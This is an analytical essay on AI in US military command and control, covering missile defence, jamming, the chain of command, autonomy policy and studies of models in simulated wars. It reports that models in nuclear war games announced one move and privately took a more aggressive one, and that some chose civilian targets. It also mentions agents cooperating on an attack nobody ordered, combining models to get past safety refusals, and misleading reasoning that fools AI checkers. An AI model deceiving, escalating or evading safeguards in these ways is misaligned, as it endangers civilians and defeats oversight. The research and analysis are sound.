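Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that Guetlein said in March 2026, after a live demonstration, that the network was so far "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems. That is respectable for new software, but it is not yet a reason to replace the old systems. The programme's first large-scale tests also concentrated on command software, according to DefenseScoop. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, told a conference that the team had completed two live-fire exercises in eight months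 and had deliberately said nothing about them until afterwards. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how many targets the exercises included or how often the software chose the right interceptor.

Golden Dome has some of the advantages that helped SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s: it has one main job, and every service has the same reason to cooperate against a missile. Space4Peace's *Golden Dome to require unprecedented coordination between U.S. combatant commands* reports that Northern Command and Space Command asked to write the requirements together. Speed matters too, because a long-range missile's rocket burns for only about three to five minutes, and an interceptor must launch almost at once to hit it in that time. A satellite link adds little delay by comparison, but a telephone call between two headquarters adds a significant one. Success would be good evidence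 that one system can direct weapons from several services against missiles, but much weaker evidence that one could do so in a land war, where it is often hard to tell what counts as a target.

### Broken links and jamming

In August 2025 the U.S. Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite network, went down. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that two dozen boats lost contact and drifted for almost an hour. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August and quotes the Pentagon's reply that it uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems". The Pentagon as a whole may have such systems, but none kept these boats connected.

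In a test four months earlier, Starlink had struggled to provide enough bandwidth for several boats and flying drones at once. A Navy report quoted by Marine Link said that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also attributed the problems to radios and network equipment from two other companies, so replacing Starlink would not have solved everything.

A supplier can also cut a link on purpose. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine, many of which Russian troops had been using. As a result, some Russian units lost their means of controlling their drones.

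Jamming is a more constant problem in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio while watching its video, and a jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most.

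One response is to let the drone finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software on the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 CSIS study that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Wartime estimates are rough, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to adopt the software.

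Both sides also fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps full control, although the spool limits the drone's range and the fibre can snag or break. Jamming therefore encourages on-board autonomy but does not make it necessary. Even when a drone steers itself for the last 300 metres, a person has chosen its target, perhaps from a shared map such as Ukraine's Delta.

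### The CAP theorem

Suppose two groups of drones, one north of a hill and one south of it, can both reach a missile launcher near a village. Their commander wants only one strike, because each extra explosion endangers the villagers. Jamming then stops all messages between the groups.

1. The northern group strikes the launcher and records that it has done so.
2. The southern group's software checks whether the launcher still needs to be struck.
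3. It has received exactly the same messages as it would have if the northern group had done nothing.
4. If it has to answer, it must therefore give the same answer in both cases: the launcher has not been struck.
5. It can avoid this mistake only by waiting for news from the north, and the wait may last as long as the jamming.

Computer scientists call this result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it for web services in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means that anyone who reads a record gets the latest version. Availability means that every working computer answers every request. Partition tolerance means that these guarantees still hold when the network loses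 any number of messages. No system can provide all three. An army cannot prevent all jamming, so in practice it has to choose between consistency and availability.

A second strike on a wrecked launcher may only waste a missile, but a lost order to stop is worse. Suppose the commander learns that the supposed launcher is a school bus and cancels the attack, but only the northern group receives the message. The southern group will attack the bus unless it already stopped because it lost contact.

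Better computers cannot remove this dilemma, but planning can make it less dangerous. The commander could assign the launcher to the northern group in advance, so that the southern group never attacks it, but if the northern drones all crash, the launcher survives. The commander could also give permission to strike that expires after ten minutes without contact. This requires reliable clocks, and a cancelled strike could still take place during those ten minutes.

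Gilbert and Lynch show that the theorem still holds even when computers have clocks. Clocks let a computer conclude, after a set time, that a message is lost, and they make it possible to limit how long old information survives once messages get through again. That helps a bank, which can correct an account later, but an army can't undo the shots once two of its groups have both fired.

The theorem also assumes that the two groups can learn about each other's actions only through the network. Real drones have cameras, so the southern group might see a burning launcher, but it could not have learned about the cancelled order that way.

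### Directing a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that divide up a task among themselves. In October 2016, three Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The drones made decisions together and flew in formation, and the Pentagon described them as sharing "one distributed brain". By the logic of the CAP theorem, if jamming split such a swarm in two, each group would have to make its own decisions to keep operating.

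Swarms require fewer people per machine. In field tests that DARPA finished in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 small drones and ground robots. That person's measured workload passed the researchers' threshold for overload only occasionally, for a few minutes at a time. The machines faced no real enemy, so the tests are better evidence of how many machines a person can supervise than of how well the machines would fight.

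The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Swarm Forge, a project to test new ways of fighting with AI. The same month, the Pentagon announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into tasks for groups of drones. An officer might write, "Watch both bridges until dark, and keep away from the hospital", and the software would assign drones to each place. The Pentagon clearly wants this software, but the contest's announcement doesn't establish that anyone can make it work reliably.

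Translation software already helps with a simpler part of the problem. Osborn (2026) describes a Curtiss-Wright product that converts messages between Link 16, other military networks and MAVLink, a common protocol for drones. The company says this lets a command system send missions directly to drones. Osborn also writes that the time from detecting a target to firing has fallen to "milliseconds", but elsewhere in the article gives seconds. Software might convert a message in milliseconds, but nobody could read it or approve a strike in that time. Osborn's claims come from Army officials and Curtiss-Wright, and no published test supports them.

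### What staff can tell a driverless car

Civilian driverless cars show how a company can run a large fleet without driving each vehicle. Waymo's cars in American cities steer and brake by themselves. In an unclear situation, such as when a lorry is blocking the lane, the car sends pictures and a question to a staff member, who may answer or suggest a path. The car's own software still decides whether the path is safe, and staff do not normally steer. In early 2026 Waymo told a senator that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

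That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some asked staff to confirm this first. So many requests arrived together that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked streets. The shortage of staff was enough to cause these delays even if the radio links worked.

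A military controller would face a worse version of the same problem, since an attack tends to confuse many machines at once. Stopping also usually makes a car safer, which is often not true for a drone over a battlefield.

### Whether on-board autonomy weakens the centre

One answer is that a central controller does not control the decisions a drone makes for itself. The drone acts on details that never reached headquarters, and when jamming cuts it off, nobody can redirect it or call it back. Satellites can also be cut off from central control. Raytheon told GAO that it had underestimated the work needed to make its satellites cope with events such as losing the network and having to operate alone. It gave up a contract to build seven of them, partly for that reason.

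A centre can direct many more machines if it sends them goals instead of steering them. Sending each drone a 2,000-byte set of goals every ten minutes takes an average of only 27 bits a second. A Link 16 radio at its slower rate cannot carry one video stream, but by this calculation it could carry separate goals for more than 4,000 drones. If they all had the same goals, one broadcast would be enough. The centre would also need fewer people. If a thousand drones flew in swarms of 100, they might need ten supervisors instead of 1,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse an order.

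Both answers are right, but about different kinds of control. Autonomy weakens the centre's hold on what each machine does at a given moment and strengthens its hold on what all of them are trying to do. How much control remains when a link fails depends largely on the orders a machine received beforehand:

| Order for a lost link | What the centre still controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
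| Stop or return to base | Whether the machine attacks at all | An enemy can halt the force by jamming it |
| Finish the current task | The choice of target | The commander may have cancelled the task |
| Choose new targets within set limits | Only the limits | Nobody can stop a mistake while the link is down |

An army that expects heavy jamming has reason to choose the third order, while one that mainly fears an accident or a mutiny has reason to choose the first. The same drone could carry out either order, so observers can learn little from its hardware about who controls it.

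These physical limits are also weakest when a government uses drones and cameras against its own citizens, which is where many people would most fear a single controller. The government can rely on fibre-optic cables, mobile phone masts and nearby computers, and its opponents are unlikely to have many jammers. It could receive far more video and lose contact far less often than an army fighting abroad.

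## Who may order the use of force

A drone that loses its communications link follows the orders it already has, which someone needed authority to give. In the United States, that authority passes from the President through a short chain of people. Software has no formal place in the chain, but it increasingly influences their decisions.

### From the President to the unit

The Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief, although only Congress can declare war or provide the money for one. Under a 1986 law, orders to a combatant command go from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the President and may pass on orders but commands no forces. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force are also outside the chain of command, because they supply forces for others to command.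 The law sets this route "unless otherwise directed by the President", so the President can change it.

The CIA has a separate chain of command. A covert operation, such as a secret drone strike, needs the President's written approval, and a combatant commander cannot order the CIA to carry one out. If the CIA and a commander disagree over which of them should use a drone, the President may have to decide.

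No President can approve every shot, so commanders delegate many of these decisions through rules of engagement, which tell forces when and against whom they may use force. A ship's captain, for example, may shoot down an attacking missile without asking anyone. Other decisions need approval from higher up. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. He may have agreed with every proposal, or his approval may have become a formality.

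Software can affect who makes a decision even when it doesn't make the decision itself. Under Rumsfeld's rule, commanders could have approved a strike if a program estimated 29 deaths, but the decision would have gone to him if it estimated 31. Underestimating the deaths by two could therefore have removed the most senior check.

Mission command gives subordinates more than the power to shoot, because they also have a duty to use their initiative to achieve what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues trace it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. For example, a lieutenant ordered to stop enemy trucks from crossing a river before dawn might plan to destroy the bridge, then find it full of refugees and block the road instead. A machine could also choose between the bridge and the road, but it would need to understand why the refugees matter. Hepworth and colleagues think machines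 can satisfy several principles of mission command in some situations but not in others.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and an official quoted by the Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

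The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot chooses the aircraft it chases.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. Its main requirements are:

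- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- Engineers must check the hardware and software rigorously, and test the weapon in realistic conditions.
- Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

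"Appropriate" could mean a few seconds of supervision for a gun defending against ten missiles, or a careful check of each target for a drone above a city. The directive also places few requirements on software that only recommends targets. A system such as Maven can rank a thousand targets without going through the senior review if an operator selects which to attack, even if that operator almost always follows the ranking.

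On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for annual reviews, because AI is changing quickly. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

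The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was still no public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, but a 2023 law requires it to report any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days.

Other guidance has already changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that people initiate actions in current practice. Under the future arrangement, an attack could go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets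 autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing the present and the passage about AI initiating actions concerns future systems.

### What Congress has required

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell lawmakers when it waives the directive, but does not specify who must make a targeting decision. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

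The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act contains another proposal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The first phrase comes from the directive. If the draft became law, a defense secretary could no longer remove that requirement by signing a new directive, but the Pentagon would still have wide discretion over what "appropriate" means.

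### Nuclear weapons

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The two-person rule applies further down the chain of command. In an underground missile launch centre, for example, two officers must confirm that an order is genuine and turn their launch keys together. This stops one officer from launching a missile alone, but it does not give the two officers the right to question the President's judgment.

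In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. But Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later said that in 1974, as President Nixon's government collapsed, he told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him. This would have given Schlesinger a veto that no law provided.

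AI could influence a nuclear decision without being able to launch a weapon. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make them. His command was exploring how AI could speed up the collection and sharing of data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings and nuclear orders, though this does not mean an AI model in NC3 would be able to launch weapons.

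AI is more likely to be used to warn of an attack. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the President might have only a few minutes to decide. The United States looks for confirmation from both infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's heat, and radars, which detect the missile itself. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise loaded into a warning computer appeared to show a large Soviet attack, but staff checked the sensors directly and found no missiles.

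An AI model that combined the satellite and radar data might spot a real attack sooner. But if one model interpreted both, a single mistake could make the two sources appear to agree. Keeping two separate models, or letting staff see the raw data, would preserve more of the protection that comes from checking one source against the other.

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to verify compliance. A month later Congress wrote into the fiscal 2025 defence act a policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a President's nuclear decision. The act does not forbid AI from advising the President or assessing a warning.

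Biden's government had also barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. That rule covered warnings as well as launches, but it was in the guidance for a 2024 memorandum, which Trump's memorandum replaced. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The classified annex it orders might contain a similar rule, and the 2024 defence law remains in force. Even so, Trump was able to revoke one of the clearest American rules on AI and nuclear weapons without asking Congress.

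### How much an approval means

People can keep their formal authority and still lose the time or the inclination to use it. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 of Maven's recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This estimate combines a claim about how many recommendations the software can produce with the size of a team in an Army exercise. No published evidence shows 20 people handling 1,000 recommendations in an hour.

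People would also not spend the average time on every recommendation. Twenty people have 1,200 working minutes in an hour. If 100 of the recommendations were near homes or hospitals and needed ten minutes each, they would take 1,000 minutes, leaving about 13 seconds for each of the other 900. The team could judge fewer recommendations, but only if its commander accepted a slower pace.

More time would not necessarily fix automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did tasks in a simple flight simulator. All of them had accurate gauges, and half also had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, about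 65% of its users followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

The researchers later found that pairs made these mistakes as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but it did not help them notice problems the computer had missed. Two signatures on a strike order may therefore offer much less protection than they appear to, especially if both people rely on the same screen.

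Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger test, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated military task, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew nothing were slightly wary of it. The excess trust levelled off among people who knew more. This is another reason to doubt that an eight-hour course on Maven is enough.

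Neither experiment used officers responsible for real strikes. Officers have more training and more to lose, but they also work under more pressure. A case from the 2003 Iraq war suggests that the problem occurs in practice. An American Patriot air-defence battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men on board. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time to decide and poor information.

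Written rules can also have little effect on how people build weapons. In October 2026, GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles are guidance, not binding rules.

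The office that promotes those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon was adopting AI faster than it was staffing the office meant to help supervise it, although these figures are not evidence that any weapon is unsafe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

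The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over whether a company could keep limits on the military's use of its model, in this case Claude. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and Claude was for a time the only advanced language model on the department's most secret networks. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

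In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy called for contracts to allow "any lawful use". Under such a clause, the Pentagon could use a company's model for anything the law permits, and the company could not add its own limits. The clause matters where the law allows more than the company would. For example, the government can legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

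In February Anthropic refused to drop its limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation cancelled its military contracts and barred other contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally available records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, which surveillance law had not anticipated. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either thing Anthropic had prohibited. It objected that lawful military decisions belong to officials who answer to elected leaders, and that a private company should not be able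 to veto those decisions. It also feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused a task during an operation.

The government can reasonably worry that a company's managers are not elected and that the limits they set could change with its owners or commercial interests. But the company also has reason to worry, because "lawful" is a weaker safeguard when the government writes many of the rules and secrecy keeps courts from seeing how it applies them.

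Two courts reached different results on much the same facts:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" might compromise a national security system | "Any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

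*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court in Washington found no such retaliation and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a particular contract term. The Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before the designation, but the court called this a harmless error.

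The appeals court accepted that the law did not require Anthropic to have intended harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's decision relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as the other law does.

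Some of the evidence favoured Anthropic. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The court still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory offer updates. A supplier can train a model to refuse some requests even after the supplier loses access to it, but this would be true of any supplier, including one that accepted "any lawful use".

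On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the law that the appeals court considered.

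The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon depended on one company. A Pentagon official admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on that supplier, and US forces were using its model in the war with Iran at about the time Hegseth signed the designation.

Trump's June memorandum applies the same lesson to every supplier by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum itself refers to companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies, and lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year.

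This change has a good military justification, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. But it also removes one of the few parties outside the government that could refuse. Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to find suppliers that would accept its terms, and did not stop it from using AI in targeting. One company's refusal is therefore a weak obstacle to unified control unless its competitors refuse too.

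### Who can change the rules

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which seems to leave no place for an AI commander. But this is a president's definition, and a later president could change it. Many other parts of the command structure are almost as easy to alter:

| Rule | Who can change it | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Route of orders from the President to a commander | The President | Congress could amend the 1986 law |
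| Number and tasks of the combatant commands | The President | Congress must receive notice within 60 days, and the Senate confirms commanders |
| Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary or deputy | Congress must receive notice within 30 days |
| Rules of engagement | The President, the secretary and commanders | The laws of war still apply |
| Laws on budgets and surveillance | Congress | The President can veto a bill, and courts can strike down a law |

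Press reports have said that Congress must approve the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but the President can create it under existing law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Trump re-established Space Command this way in 2019. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants for the new command may still need legislation.

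The Pentagon is already preparing for Congress to do nothing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already has, so he could not give the command its own budget without Congress, but he could give one officer much more control over the military's robots.

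The command structure therefore firmly limits everyone except the people at the top. A general who connected every drone in the armed forces would have no right to command the CIA's drones, and a company that supplied all the software would have no right to order a strike. The President already has authority over both the armed forces and the CIA, so unified control would require no new office, but the President would still have to get around the vetoes held by Congress, the courts and the people who carry out orders.

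American troops must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. In less obvious cases they usually presume that an order is lawful, and an officer who wrongly refuses may face a court-martial. The duty to refuse is a weaker check than a law requiring a second official to sign the order, but a president cannot remove it by directive. Replacing the troops with machines could remove it, so AI-enabled coups are a concern even if the formal chain of command never changes.

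## Whether AI models could run such a system

A president could replace soldiers and staff officers with a unified controlling system only if AI models could do their jobs. The model in charge would have to carry out long sequences of actions without a serious mistake while an enemy tried to deceive it. It would probably run as thousands of copies, which would all have to pursue the same goal. Models have become much better at long tasks, but in experiments they still make reckless choices under pressure. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered.

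### Long sequences of action

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's chart showed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

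These figures are approximate. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut recent models' results by up to 20%. The tasks are also mostly software problems, with no enemy changing the situation during the task. Even so, nobody can now safely assume that models will lose track of a long task.

A 50% success rate is far too low for ordering strikes. If a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/16. Such a model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes. Real failures tend to cluster around difficult steps, so this is only a rough guide.

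The same problem appears when a task consists of separate steps, such as checking a target, clearing the airspace and moving a drone. If a single failure ruins the result and the failures are independent, the chances multiply:

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
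| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

Checking and retrying can make software much more reliable. Suppose software gets each step right 95% of the time, and a checker catches nine in ten of its errors and makes it try again. The chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right rises from 36% to about 90%. Retrying works for a draft plan or a database search, but not for a missile that has already been launched.

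### When the checkers share a mistake

A commander might ask five models to check every proposed target. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one fault in 100,000. But if the five are copies that always fail together, they will miss one in ten, the same as a single model.

Real copies fall in between. A model can give different answers to the same question, so asking it five times may catch a random slip. Asking again helps much less if the model never learned to recognise a certain kind of decoy. If one fault in 100 is of a kind that every copy misses, at least one in 100 will get through, 1,000 times as many as with independent checkers.

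*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that fleets built on one or two models can fail together, for the same reason, in ways that tests of a single system cannot reveal. A shared supplier therefore creates a risk even if nobody has tampered with its model.

Combining different models also creates safety problems. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two apparently safe models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows that testing each model separately may reveal little about the safety of the combined system.

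A misleading explanation can also fool an AI checker. In a 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. A checker that looks at the original photograph is therefore safer than one that reads another model's account of it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave when an opponent may be lying. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

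On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew what had happened.

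At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's list of options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear option and the program's accident rule turned it into all-out war. Claude often threatened all-out war but never started one.

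GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it won none of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used these weapons in all of them. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

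The models also deceived each other and failed to see through deception. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike but still predicted only a threat, and GPT-5.2 struck that turn.

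An enemy could exploit this weakness in a controller that directed a whole country's forces by behaving predictably for weeks, then breaking the pattern once the controller had learned it. Human commanders fall for the same trick, but separate commanders may notice different things, and one of them may hold back some forces.

The games also offer some evidence about whether copies of one model would cooperate. Two copies of Claude, placed on opposite sides, began using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had beaten the other by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Claudes did not become allies, because each pursued the goals of the country it represented. Copies of one model in 50 rival headquarters would not necessarily act together.

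### Civilian targets in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models would respect the law on targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

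LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The models accepted more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that covered only the early turns would have missed that increase.

Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and the three models in the study are now old. The models Payne tested are newer, but their successors may behave differently. His scenarios also encouraged aggression. In one, he told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and he profiled one leader as a risk-taker. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

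Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same instructions. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but the study used older models.

A deployed system would differ from these simulations in ways that could make it safer or more dangerous. Its model might have extra military training, and software might block attacks on places such as hospitals. Officers would review its proposals, though they might accept them too readily. The system might also receive false data from an enemy, which a simplified written scenario leaves out. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature military planning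 systems are.

The simulations are most useful for identifying faults to look for. If a model becomes more aggressive near a deadline in a game, testers should check whether Maven's language-model tools recommend riskier strikes when time is short. A good result in a game would be much less informative, because no set of games covers every situation that might arise in a war.

### Testing agents before they enter service

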